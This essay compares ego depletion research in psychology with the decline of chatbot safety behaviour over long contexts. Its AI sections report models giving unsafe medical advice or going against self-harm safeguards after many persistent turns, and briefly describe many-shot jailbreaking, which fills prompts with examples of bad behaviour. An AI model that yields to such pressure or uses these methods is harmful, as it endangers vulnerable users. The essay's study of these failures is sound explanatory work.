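# Willpower depletion in people and the weakening of AI safety behaviour over long contexts

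## What is being compared

Ego depletion is the claim, from social psychology, that using self-control on one task leaves a person with less of it for the next. Something that looks similar happens in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model that refuses a harmful request at the start of a conversation may comply with it many messages later.

### A dieter and a chatbot

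A dieter may refuse biscuits in the morning and eat them at night. In *An Ecological Momentary Assessment of Lapse Occurrence in Dieters*, McKee, Ntoumanis and Taylor (2014) gave mobile phones to 80 people who were dieting. For seven days, participants logged each sudden urge that brought them close to breaking their diet, within 15 minutes if possible, and noted whether they had given in. Lapses were more likely in the evening (from 5 p.m.). According to Time magazine, participants gave in about half the time.

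McKee and colleagues had a reason to expect this. If each act of restraint uses up some of a limited supply of willpower, a dieter who has been resisting since breakfast has less left by dinner. But lapses were also more common with stronger temptations, the presence of other people and exposure to food, and an evening out can involve all of these. A review of diary studies of this kind, *Applying Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA) to Understand Overweight and Obesity*, found that the most common predictors of a lapse were available food and the sight of it, followed by missed meals and watching television. The timing of a lapse alone therefore does not show that the dieter's self-control has weakened, because the temptation may have grown instead.

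In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested how safely a chatbot replied as conversations grew longer. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the kind of request for specialised medical advice that should go to a doctor. A second copy of the model played the user and kept pursuing the same aim in every message. A separate program, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Across 2,500 conversations, it labelled 100% of the first replies safe, but only 22% of the fifty-first. Salmani and Lewis do not attribute the drop to length alone, because the number of turns, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own earlier replies all grew together.

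OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a similar failure in ChatGPT. When someone first mentions suicidal intent, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline, but after many messages over a long period, it might give an answer that goes against OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happens.

### Self-control and ego depletion

*The Strength Model of Self-Control* (Baumeister, Vohs and Tice, 2007) defines self-control as the capacity to alter one's own responses, especially to bring them into line with standards such as morals, social expectations and long-term goals. The important part is overriding a usual response, as a hungry dieter does by leaving food on the table. *Self-Regulation and Depletion of Limited Resources* (Muraven and Baumeister, 2000) does not count solving a mathematics problem as self-control because, although it can be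 hard work, it involves little overriding of an urge. The theory of ego depletion is therefore narrower than the everyday idea that people get tired and do things badly.

Baumeister, Bratslavsky, Muraven and colleagues (1998) first proposed, in *Ego depletion*, that choice, self-regulation and other acts of will may all draw on a common inner resource. The name is a tribute to Freud, who thought of the self as partly made of energy (Baumeister and Vohs, 2016).

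Self-control could be limited without being used up. Muraven and Baumeister compared their proposal with working memory, the small store that holds, for example, a telephone number while a person looks for a pen. Holding the number leaves less room for other things, but the whole store is free again once the number is written down. Ego depletion requires an aftereffect, so the person must still do worse on a second task after finishing the first. The effect must also carry over between unrelated tasks. According to the theory, a clerk who has kept her temper with customers all day should find it harder to resist biscuits at night.

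Writers use "ego depletion" to mean both the drop in performance and the state of diminished resources that would explain it. The two should be kept apart because the drop could have another cause, such as a loss of interest. Researchers now dispute whether the drop occurs at all, after large replications found little or no effect. Baumgart and Rahal, in the teaching text *Ego Depletion*, conclude that several hundred published studies have not settled whether the effect exists.

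### How a language model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) equates about 4,000 tokens with a long essay and a million tokens with several long novels.

To write a reply, the program repeats one step. It takes all the tokens so far, puts them through a long calculation, and arrives at a probability for every token it could write next. It picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the calculation again on a text that is now one token longer. In symbols, each step computes

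P(next token | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ ; θ)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the tokens so far, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the calculation goes.

The tokens x₁ to xₜ are the model's context, which is all the text it can draw on when it writes the next token. In a chatbot, this includes the operator's instructions (which the user usually does not see), the user's messages and attached documents, and the model's own earlier replies. The context window is the most text the model can take in at once.

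A turn is one message in the conversation, from the user or from the model. Some researchers count a question and its answer together as one turn, so published counts are not always comparable. Salmani and Lewis number messages by "depth", with the opening request at 0 and the first reply at 1, so their depth of 101 is the fifty-first reply.

Developers produce a model's weights in stages. They first train the model to predict text from an enormous collection, which leaves it able to continue almost any kind of writing, including harmful kinds. They then train it to behave as an assistant. Safety training is the part of this later training that deals with harmful requests and dangerous situations. Developers adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to respond to these in the ways they want and less likely to respond in other ways.

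Safety training is best known for producing refusals, in which the model declines to do what the user asked, but other replies also count as safe. OpenAI trains its models to respond to talk of self-harm with supportive language and a referral to help. A newer OpenAI method, called safe completions, has the model give a partial or high-level answer where the detail could be dangerous. A fall in the share of safe replies is therefore not quite the same as a fall in refusals.

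Some chatbot failures occur outside the model. OpenAI runs classifiers, separate programs that check replies and block the bad ones, and it reports that some content got through because a classifier rated it as less serious than it was. This can happen as easily early in a conversation as late in one.

### What changes during a conversation

The weights stay fixed. In the formula above, θ is the same at the fifty-first reply as at the first, and only the list of tokens has grown. When OpenAI writes that parts of the safety training "may degrade" in long exchanges, this cannot mean that the conversation has worn the training away. The weights that made a refusal very probable after one message make it less probable after a hundred. The weakening is a difference between two probabilities:

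P(safe reply | short context ; θ) > P(safe reply | long context ; θ)

Earlier events in a conversation can affect a later reply only through the context. If the model refused in its third reply, the context for its ninth still contains that refusal and any concessions it made in between. The software usually stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recalculating them, and this store grows with the conversation. But everything in it can be recomputed from the text and the weights, and doing so would leave the next-token probabilities unchanged apart from small numerical differences.

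Researchers can copy a conversation with an AI model at any point and continue it in two different ways from an identical start. In the shorter of their two experiments, Salmani and Lewis generated two alternatives at every turn until each opening request had branched into 2,048 complete conversations. Psychologists cannot return a person to an earlier state, so they have to compare groups of people, or one person at different times, and hope that the other differences even out.

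Their experiment also happens to show how much a model's behaviour depends on context. The persistent user and the assistant ran on the same weights and differed only in their instructions and assigned roles, yet one pressed for harmful advice and the other, at least at first, refused to give it.

A new conversation starts with the same weights but without the old text. If the operator's instructions and the opening message are also the same, the probabilities return to what they were at the start of the first conversation. Memory features are the exception. ChatGPT can refer to previous conversations, and THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) noted that this makes consistent safety behaviour harder to maintain. OpenAI has since described "safety summaries", short notes that give the model earlier safety-related context. Both features leave the weights unchanged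 and add information about earlier events to the context.

A model can also learn from its context, in a limited sense. Suppose a prompt contains five English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a sixth English word on its own. A capable model will continue with the French for the sixth, even without being told to translate. This is called in-context learning. The examples change what the model does without changing its weights, and the effect lasts only while they are in the context. Anthropic found that performance on a range of harmless tasks improves in a regular way as the number of examples grows. The same process can work against safety training, as when Anil et al. (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, filled prompts with hundreds of examples of bad behaviour.

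### Three possible relations

The fading of self-control in people and of safety behaviour in models could be related in any of three ways, which two stopped cars can illustrate. If both cars run on petrol and have empty tanks, they stopped through the same mechanism. If one is a petrol car with an empty tank and the other an electric car with a flat battery, the mechanisms differ, but the explanation is the same at a more abstract level. Driving drained a store of energy, and refilling the store will get the car moving. If one car has an empty tank and the driver of the other has pulled over to take a call, the cars have nothing in common except that they are not moving.

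One possible claim is that people and models fail through **the same mechanism**, a process with corresponding parts that interact in the same way. Brains and computer chips are made of different materials, so the claim has to be about how the process is organised. If ego depletion really is the draining of a resource, anyone making this claim must find a quantity in the model that each refusal lowers, that stays low afterwards, and that makes the next refusal less likely even when the next request is about something else. If such a quantity existed, experiments on people would be direct evidence about models, and vice versa.

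A person and a model might perform the same abstract function through different mechanisms. Each might have a process that holds a standard against an opposing pull and weakens as the episode goes on, even if their inner workings have nothing in common. Muraven and Baumeister allowed for this kind of distinction within psychology. They wrote that self-control could in principle work like a skill, a schema (a mental programme that is easier to use again once active) or a strength that runs down. Any of these would override an urge, but a schema should make a second act of self-control easier, while a draining strength should make it harder.

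The difficulty in claiming that people and models share a function is describing that function precisely enough that a system could lack it. "Resists for a while and then gives in" is too loose, since it also fits a dam or a door lock and only restates the outcome. A useful description would specify what the process responds to, what weakens it and what restores it. Findings about these features could then carry over from people to models, but findings about blood sugar or tokens could not.

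In one version of the comparison, only the outcomes are similar. A person's willpower and an AI's safety behaviour both weaken, but for unrelated reasons, so knowing why one weakens is no basis for predictions about the other. If rest helps a dieter and a fresh conversation helps a chatbot, that is a coincidence. The comparison may still be useful for describing the pattern to someone new to it.

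Whether willpower depletion and the weakening of AI safety behaviour share a mechanism may depend on what fills the long context. It could contain examples of bad behaviour, text that only adds length, repeated pressure from a user, or a conversation that gradually moves the model away from its trained character. One of these might resemble a human process more closely than the others. The comparison also depends on whether ego depletion occurs in people. If it doesn't, the comparison will have to be with whatever does explain why dieters break their diets in the evening.

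## The two-task experiment and its replications

Most of the evidence for ego depletion comes from two-task experiments. One group begins with a task that demands self-control, and another with an easier task. Both groups then do the same second task, which also demands self-control. Because researchers assign people to the groups at random, a clear difference in how the groups perform on the second task probably comes from the first task.

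### Radishes and chocolate

Baumgart and Rahal describe the best-known two-task experiment, which comes from Baumeister and colleagues' original 1998 paper. The experimenters told participants that they were studying taste. One group had to eat radishes while leaving alone the chocolate and cookies in front of them. A second group ate the sweets, which should take little willpower. A third group tasted nothing. Everyone then filled in questionnaires and tried to solve a puzzle that, unknown to them, had no solution. The experimenters timed how long each person kept trying.

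People in the radish group gave up after about 8 minutes on average, compared with about 19 minutes for the chocolate group. The group without food also lasted longer than the radish group, so the difference was not simply due to chocolate giving people energy or cheering them up. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that resisting the sweets had drained something that people needed for the puzzle. But the radish group may instead have quit because they were annoyed with the experimenter for making them eat radishes beside a plate of cookies, and giving up early on an impossible puzzle is not obviously a failure of self-control.

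Other researchers then ran conceptual replications, which test the same idea with different methods, in this case new pairs of tasks. Some asked people to suppress a thought or hide their feelings during a film. Others used the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word and ignores its meaning, for example by answering "red" when the word "blue" is printed in red.

### What the effect size means

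By 2010 there were enough of these experiments for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. In *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010), Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests from 83 studies and found an average effect size (d) of 0.62.

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores:

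d = (control group's average − depleted group's average) / standard deviation

If persistence at a puzzle has a standard deviation of five minutes, the depleted group would give up about three minutes sooner than the control group at d = 0.62, and 18 seconds sooner at d = 0.06, a figure from one of the later replications.

Even at 0.62, many depleted people do better than many people in the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a random control participant beats a random depleted one is

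Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. This gives about 67% for an effect of 0.62 and about 52% for 0.06, barely better than a coin toss.

Small effects also take far more people to detect. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

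n ≈ 15.7 / d²

or about 41 for an effect of 0.62 and about 4,360 for an effect of 0.06.

If the true effect is 0.06 and a researcher tests 40 people per group, only a measured effect of about 0.45 or more will count as significant. Most such experiments will find no significant effect. The few that find one will report an effect at least seven times the true size.

### Missing studies

Journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results, and researchers often do not write up the rest. Of the 198 tests that Hagger and colleagues collected, 47 were not significant, but nobody knew how many more had gone unpublished. The narrow 95% confidence interval around their estimate (0.57 to 0.67) allows for chance variation among the studies they collected, but not for studies missing from the collection.

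Carter and McCullough reanalysed the same data, looking for signs of missing studies. If nothing is missing, small and large studies should find the same effect on average, with the small ones scattered more widely around it. If nonsignificant results are missing, the published small studies will show larger effects, because they needed larger effects to reach significance. A correction known as PET (the precision-effect test) fits a line through the published results:

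dᵢ = b₀ + b₁ × SEᵢ

Here dᵢ is the effect in study i, and SEᵢ is its standard error, which gets smaller as the study gets larger. The corrected estimate is b₀, the effect the line predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. According to *Cognitive Reserve?*, this correction changed the positive effect in Hagger and colleagues' data to a slightly negative one.

The correction is rough. Small studies might find larger effects for a legitimate reason, for example if researchers who test fewer people give them harder tasks. The method also extends the line beyond the data, since no study has a standard error of zero. The negative estimate is therefore poor evidence that using self-control improves self-control, but it did give researchers good reason to doubt the estimate of 0.62.

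In 2015, Carter, Kofler and colleagues analysed a new collection of studies in *A series of meta-analytic tests of the depletion effect*. They set stricter rules for which experiments to include and searched for unpublished ones. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, they found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardised test, and could not distinguish the average effect from zero for the other kinds of second task.

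Defenders of the theory objected that this covered only a small part of the literature. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, predicted that they would also question the use of unpublished work. Unpublished experiments have not been peer reviewed, and some may have stayed unpublished because they were badly done. But leaving them out brings back the original problem of publication bias.

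Perhaps only some first tasks deplete willpower. Junhua Dang tested this in another meta-analysis, which Baumgart and Rahal describe. He compared eight common first tasks and found that hiding emotions during a film had the strongest effect, while two others had no significant effect. After correction for publication bias, the effect was no longer significant across all the tasks, but it was significant for a smaller set that he judged reliable, including the emotional film and the Stroop task. In any set of eight tasks, some will come out ahead by luck, so the tasks that did best needed a new test.

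### Three multi-laboratory tests

Several laboratories can avoid publication bias by each running the same new experiment, preregistering it (publicly fixing the hypothesis and analysis before they see the data), and publishing the combined result whatever it is. Psychologists have published three large tests of this kind using short first tasks.

Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis organised the first, published in 2016, with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. In the first task, which ran on a computer, participants responded to the letter "e", and the depletion group followed more complicated rules. The second was a multi-source interference task, in which people see three digits and must report the odd one out while ignoring its position. The average effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, compared with 0.62 in Hagger's own earlier meta-analysis. According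 to Discover, 22 of the 23 laboratories had predicted at least a small effect.

In *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2016), Dang explained the failure by pointing out that the replication had used only part of the original letter task. In Baumeister's version, which uses hard-to-read text, people first cross out every "e" on a page until this becomes a habit, then get more complicated rules that require them to override it. The replication kept the complicated rules but left out the habit, which people must override for the task to test self-control.

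For the second multi-laboratory test, Dang therefore chose a different pair of tasks, which had produced an effect of 0.48 in an earlier preregistered experiment. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021) analysed data from 1,775 people in 12 laboratories. The depletion group did 256 trials of the Stroop task, and the word and ink colour conflicted on three-quarters of them. For the control group, the word and colour always matched. Everyone then did an antisaccade task, in which a sign flashes on one side of the screen and the person must look the other way fast enough to catch a letter that appears for a tenth of a second.

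The depletion group made slightly more errors, a difference that was only just statistically significant (d = 0.10, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.19). They were also slower, with the same effect size. When Dang and colleagues excluded people who might have been guessing, the effect on speed rose to 0.16, but they had not preregistered this exclusion. They calculated that a study needs 1,571 people per group for 80% power to detect an effect of 0.10, and they had fewer than 900 per group.

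The third test is the hardest for defenders of the theory to dismiss, because people who believed in it helped to design it. Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* reports that Baumeister and his long-standing collaborator, Kathleen Vohs, planned their own replication after the 2016 failure. Vohs later led a large one, which Baumeister did not co-author. Experts on ego depletion proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work. Mark Muraven, who had worked on the 1998 experiments, ran one of the laboratories.

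Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories. Each laboratory chose one of two procedures:

- In 20 laboratories, people crossed out every "e" on a page. On the next page, the depletion group had to follow new rules that depended on nearby vowels, so this version included the habit. Everyone then tried to trace figures without lifting the pen or going over a line twice. Two of the three figures were impossible, and the measure combined how long people tried with how many attempts they made.
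- In 16 laboratories, people wrote for five minutes about a recent trip, and the depletion group had to avoid any word containing "a" or "n". Everyone then made estimates that they could not simply look up in memory, such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

The overall effect was d = 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. Muraven's laboratory found −0.02.

A result that is not significant may only mean that the study was too small. Vohs and colleagues therefore also compared the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis of an effect of around 0.30, roughly midway between the 2010 and 2016 estimates. Their data were 4.4 times likelier if there was no effect. Someone who initially considered the two hypotheses equally likely should now give no effect a probability of about 81%. The comparison is much weaker evidence against an effect of, say, 0.08, because that would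 produce data very similar to no effect at all.

### Signs of a small effect

Vohs and colleagues had preregistered rules for excluding participants, for example for making too many errors on the letter task or using a phone. These rules excluded 30% of the participants, far more than they expected. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, but a comparison of the two hypotheses on the full sample favoured neither.

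One argument for using the full sample is that the people who made many errors under the harder letter rules may have been the ones the task tired most. But Vohs and colleagues decided to run this analysis only after seeing how many people they had excluded, and they advise low confidence in the result until someone replicates it.

The groups also differed significantly in how long they spent on the puzzle. The depletion group spent about 16 minutes 25 seconds on the figures, 27 seconds less than the control group, an effect size of 0.15. In the original 1998 experiment, the gap on an unsolvable puzzle was about 11 minutes. The experimenters stopped everyone at 20 minutes, so the true gap could be somewhat larger, but it would have to be far larger to match the original. The number of attempts hardly differed between the groups.

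The effect was also larger among people who reported that the first task had fatigued them more, as we would expect if the task depleted only some people. But people rated their fatigue after the second task, so those who had just done badly may have blamed the first task. Vohs and colleagues also tested several other possible influences, including effort, frustration and beliefs about willpower, and only fatigue mattered. With that many tests, one could easily come out significant by chance.

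### Baumeister's reply

Baumeister rejects the sceptics' reading of this evidence. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a guest essay written after a fourth multi-laboratory test came out in 2025, he calls ego depletion one of the best-replicated findings in social psychology. He cites hundreds of significant results from laboratories on several continents, many run by people he has never met, and asks critics to name a finding with a better record.

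He mainly objects that the first task in the failed replications was too weak. If people are not depleted, he argues, the experiment has not tested what depletion does to them. He likens a weak task to waking up ten minutes early and a strong one to losing four hours of sleep. One reason he gives for the weak tasks is that laboratories usually pay participants by the half hour, which leaves little time to tire them out after allowing for arrival, instructions and the second task.

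Baumeister says that he suggested several procedures for the 2016 test, but the organisers rejected them all because they wanted something quick that could run on a computer. He says he then passed on a colleague's suggestion without knowing much about it, and the organisers later said he had recommended it. According to Discover, Hagger and Chatzisarantis say they chose the tasks on his recommendation, but neither account shows whether the tasks were any good.

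Baumeister also cites Dang's reanalysis of the 2016 data, which found that the first task had mostly failed to deplete people, but that the few it did deplete performed worse, as the theory predicts. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because although random assignment makes the two groups comparable, people who find a task exhausting may differ in other ways from people who do not, such as being worse at tasks of this kind.

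The argument that the first task was too weak is less convincing for the 2021 test. Vohs and colleagues found that the depletion group rated the first task far more effortful (d = 1.64) and more frustrating (d = 1.14) than the control group did. The difference in rated effort was 3.09 for the writing procedure and 0.46 for the letter procedure. If effort depletes people, the writing procedure should have caused the larger drop in performance on the second task. The effect on the second task was instead 0.01 for the writing procedure and a non-significant 0.12 for the letter procedure.

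Baumeister could answer that effort is the wrong measure. The depletion group felt only a little more tired than the control group (d = 0.24), so perhaps they had worked hard without becoming depleted. But nobody has a direct measure of depletion, as Baumgart and Rahal point out, so researchers can only ask people how they feel. A defender of the theory can therefore explain any failure to find the effect by saying that the first task did not deplete anyone. In *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (2021), Englert and Bertrams conclude that the study by Vohs and colleagues is not evidence for either side.

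Baumeister's other main argument rests on the hundreds of positive studies. If they were only due to chance, he says, there should be as many results in the opposite direction, with people doing better after using self-control, and there are almost none. This argument assumes that researchers publish results whichever way they come out. But a researcher who expects depletion and finds the opposite is likely to assume that something went wrong, especially in a conceptual replication, where the researcher can always blame the new tasks.

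The 2021 test reported results from all 36 of its laboratories. In 13, the depletion group did slightly better than the control group. The depletion effect was significant on its own in only one laboratory, where it was 0.54. If these had been 36 separate experiments and journals had published only the significant ones, readers would have seen a single study with an effect close to the 0.62 of the 2010 meta-analysis.

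Baumeister also says that the journal's editor told Vohs and colleagues to feature the failed analysis and bury the successful one in an online supplement. Most of the detail on the full sample is in the supplement, but the paper's abstract reports the significant full-sample effect of 0.08. The failed analysis comes first in the paper, and it is the one they had preregistered.

His two arguments also conflict. Dang and colleagues (2021) report that most published experiments used first tasks of less than ten minutes. If tasks that short are too weak to deplete people, most of the hundreds of positive results cannot be evidence of depletion.

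### A longer first task

If short tasks are the problem, longer ones should help, and early results suggested that they do. Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019), in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*, had people do the Stroop task for an hour without a break. They measured self-control before and after the task to compare each person with their own starting point. Dang and colleagues (2021) cite this study and one other as finding medium to large effects after an hour or more.

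Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) took up this idea in the fourth multi-laboratory test, *Revisiting Ego Depletion*. Participants first did a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then a go/no-go task, in which they had to respond quickly to some signals and hold back on others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, some in laboratories and some online, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, and it varied between samples hardly more than chance would produce. The data were more than 700 times more likely if there was an effect than if there was none.

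With an effect of this size, a random control participant outperforms a random depleted one about 59% of the time. The effect is at least three times the one Dang and colleagues found in 2021 with a short first task, but only about half the 0.62 from the 2010 meta-analysis, which mostly covered short tasks. The 2010 figure was therefore much too high, unless short tasks somehow deplete people more than long ones.

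Baumeister thinks this should settle the matter. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who has argued against the theory for years, accepts the new result and, in *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, calls the evidence about as convincing as psychology gets. But he thinks it shows ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century, whereas the original theory claimed that a few minutes of resisting a cookie could use up a special resource for self-control. In his view, the new result does not validate the older experiments, and researchers will have to retest each claim from those experiments with longer tasks and about 320 people per study.

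Inzlicht slightly overstates the earlier replication failures. He describes two very large replications that found no effect, but leaves out the 2021 test by Dang and colleagues, which found a small one. Otherwise, he and Baumeister agree more than the titles of their essays suggest. Baumeister now describes ego depletion as a kind of fatigue, and Inzlicht welcomes this.

Even with its longer task, the 2025 experiment does not show that ego depletion carries over between unrelated kinds of self-control, as the theory claims. The antisaccade and go/no-go tasks are similar, because in both a person watches a screen and has to stop a fast, automatic response. Half an hour of the antisaccade task could make people worse at the go/no-go task because they are tired of that particular kind of work, or bored with looking at a screen. Ruling this out would require following the same long task with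 something quite different, such as resisting a plate of biscuits.

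## Why self-control might weaken with use

If using self-control on one task makes people worse at the next, some effect of the first task must last into the second. Psychologists have suggested that a reserve runs low, that what people want to do changes, that staying on task comes to seem less worthwhile, or that people believe willpower runs out. They developed most of these explanations when they thought the effect was at least six times as large as multi-laboratory tests with short tasks later found. Some of the explanations may still help explain the tiredness that follows hours of work.

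### A reserve that runs down

The idea that self-control draws on a reserve came before the experiments. Early in his career, Baumeister spent about a year reading studies of self-regulation and noticed that self-control seemed to get worse the longer people used it. Navy sonar operators could not concentrate on the screen indefinitely, even though a missed submarine might sink their ship. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both and became irritable at home. He concluded that self-control might run on some kind of energy.

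The theory amounts to simple bookkeeping. The reserve tomorrow equals the reserve today, minus the effort spent, plus recovery:

Rₜ₊₁ = Rₜ − Eₜ + Gₜ

Here R is the reserve of willpower, E is effort and G is recovery. Each time step can be an hour instead of a day, and the reserve cannot fall below zero or rise above its full level. Suppose a dieter gets up at 8 a.m. with 10 units of willpower. Each hour she uses 2 units resisting food and recovers 1, so by 6 p.m. she has none left and eats some biscuits.

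If this is right, a harder first task should cause a larger drop in performance on the second, even if the tasks have nothing in common except that both require self-control. The drop should also last until the person has recovered from the effort, whatever they believe about willpower.

The main evidence for a reserve is the two-task experiment, so the failed replications weaken the case for one, especially the 2021 replication, where there was no drop after the effortful writing task. Since nobody can measure R directly, anyone who chooses R, E and G after seeing the results can make the formula fit almost any result.

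### Saving what is left

Vohs, Baumeister and Schmeichel (2012) cite a 2003 study by Muraven and Slessareva in which offering people an incentive overcame the effect of depletion. An empty reserve cannot explain this result, because an incentive would not refill it. Some psychologists concluded that depleted people simply lack motivation.

Baumeister revised the theory instead. He now thinks that people start to hold back long before their reserve of willpower is empty, so that it never gets too low. His reason is that depleted people who exert self-control for a reward are even more depleted afterwards. He says that, similarly, people with tired muscles can push as hard as they could when fresh if they are offered enough money, but are even more tired later.

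The bookkeeping stays the same in this version, but effort becomes a choice. One way to write it is that a person makes the effort only if

Vₜ > c(Rₜ)

where V is the value of succeeding and c is the cost of the effort, which rises as the reserve falls. Someone with plenty of willpower left will bother with a pointless puzzle. Someone who is running low will save it for something more important.

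The revised theory is harder to test than the original, because it allows depleted people to do badly or well, depending on how much they care. It still predicts that people who push through for a reward will do worse on a third task. If they had only lost interest, and the reward restored it, their performance on the third task would not suffer. Baumeister reports finding this drop in performance, but if short first tasks barely deplete people, experiments that add a reward and a third task need a very large number of participants to detect it.

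### Blood sugar

Glucose, the sugar that blood carries to the brain, was the obvious candidate for the reserve. A blood test could then measure R, and G could be a glass of lemonade.

The idea that self-control drains a general fuel supply does not fit the biology well. Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control*, point to a widely shared view that the brain's total energy use stays about the same whatever a person is thinking about. They also ask why self-control would drain this supply when other brain processes that need fuel, such as vision, do not seem to. Baumeister and Vohs discuss a rival theory that merely tasting glucose is enough to help. If so, sugar must work as a signal, since tasting it does not supply the brain with fuel.

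Sugar also seems to help only some people. In *Beliefs about willpower determine the impact of glucose on self-control*, Job, Walton and colleagues (2013) found that sugar improved self-control in people who thought willpower was limited. People who thought it was plentiful did well with or without sugar. Leading people to believe they had consumed sugar did not have the same effect as consuming it, so this was not simply a placebo effect. Job and colleagues suggest that people who think willpower is limited pay closer attention to signs of how much energy they have, including bodily ones.

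These results may be unreliable. In 2016, Discover reported that researchers had found evidence of bias in the published studies of whether glucose reverses ego depletion.

A different energy store might avoid some of these problems. *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources* (Christie and Schrater, 2015) proposes that the brain protects a limited supply of glycogen, a stored form of glucose, in the cells that support its neurons. In the paper's mathematical model, the brain plans ahead and saves energy by reducing its own activity. The model can explain why people respond to rewards and why very low blood sugar impairs thinking. It shows that conserving such a reserve is biologically possible, but not that an ordinary act of self-control uses enough glycogen to matter.

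### From duties to wants

Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed that using self-control shifts people's motivation away from what they ought to do and towards what they want to do, without any resource running low. In their account, attention shifts too, so people notice temptations more and their own mistakes less. After a morning of tax forms, a person may still be able to do another hour but feel that she has earned a break.

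This can happen without a reserve. Suppose a person gives weight w to duty and the rest to desire, and resists a temptation only if

w × (value of the duty) > (1 − w) × (value of the temptation)

If the duty is worth 10 and the temptation 8, she resists at w = 0.5, because the duty's weighted value is 5 and the temptation's is 4. If a tiring task lowers w to 0.4, she gives in, because the values are now 4 and 4.8. The change in her priorities carries over from the first task, but she has not used anything up, and w could return to 0.5 as soon as something reminds her why the duty matters.

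A researcher could distinguish a shift in motivation from a depleted reserve of willpower by making the second task hard but enjoyable. Someone low on willpower should do badly at any task that demands self-control, whereas someone who has turned from duties to wants should do badly at dull proofreading but not at a difficult video game she has been looking forward to.

The effect of incentives is good evidence that motivation matters, but it does not favour this account over Baumeister's later one, which also allows incentives to work. The account also does not explain exactly why effort should lower motivation. One possibility, which Baumeister and Vohs discuss as an "implicit fulfilled contract", is that volunteers feel after the first task that they have done what they signed up for. Two-task experiments would then measure how much people feel they owe an experimenter, which would tell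 us little about dieters.

### The cost of staying on task

Robert Kurzban and colleagues explain mental effort by its opportunity cost, the value of the best thing a person could be doing instead. People can concentrate on only a few things at once, so someone doing their accounts has to put off talking to a friend or planning a holiday. In their view, the feeling of effort is the brain's running estimate of what the person is giving up. When that estimate exceeds the value of the current task, the person wants to stop.

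This predicts that the same work will feel harder with a phone on the desk than in an empty room. It also explains why paying people more for a task improves their performance even when they are exhausted, which Wiehler and colleagues consider an argument for such theories.

This explanation accounts less well for carry-over between tasks. Once the radish-eaters in the 1998 experiment moved on to the puzzle, they were no longer giving up anything by resisting the chocolate. The first task should therefore not have affected the second unless the alternatives to the puzzle had become more attractive in the meantime, perhaps because messages had accumulated on their phones. But the control group would have accumulated messages too, so this would not explain why the two groups differed.

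Wiehler and colleagues raise two other objections. If the brain can work out that another activity would be more rewarding, it could switch without first making the person feel tired. And in illnesses such as depression and burnout, fatigue stops people from enjoying the alternatives it is supposed to steer them towards.

The evidence that self-control has a cost is stronger than the evidence that this cost consists of missed opportunities. *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* describes a brain-imaging study by McGuire and Botvinick of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front of the brain that is important for mental control. The more a task engaged this area, the more people avoided the task later. In a related study, more activity in this area during a demanding task predicted a weaker response in the brain's reward system to payment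 for the task. Both results show that people treat self-control as something to use sparingly, but they would make sense whether the cost came from a dwindling reserve or from missing out on something more interesting.

### Beliefs about willpower

In *Ego depletion--is it all in your head?* (2010), Job, Dweck and Walton proposed that self-control weakens with use only in people who expect it to. In their first study, 60 people filled in a questionnaire about willpower, crossed out letters under easy or hard rules, and then did a Stroop task. People who thought willpower was limited made more errors on the Stroop task after the hard rules than after the easy ones, but people who thought it was not limited did not. In the second study, the researchers influenced people's beliefs about willpower and found the same pattern. The fourth study followed people in their everyday lives and found that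 these beliefs predicted changes in eating, procrastination and progress towards goals during demanding periods.

If depletion depends on what people believe about willpower, that would be evidence against the reserve theory, because a real reserve would drain whatever its owner believed. *Believe in your self-control* (Bermúdez and Murray, 2024) makes the same point by comparison with digestion. People in the 18th century disagreed about how digestion worked, but presumably they all digested their food in the same way. If belief is decisive, the first task only has to make people aware that they have worked hard, which those who think willpower is limited take as a reason to ease off.

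But the result would not quite have refuted Baumeister's later theory. If people hold back effort to protect a reserve, their behaviour should depend on how much they think they have left, even if they are wrong, just as a driver who thinks the tank is nearly empty slows down to save petrol.

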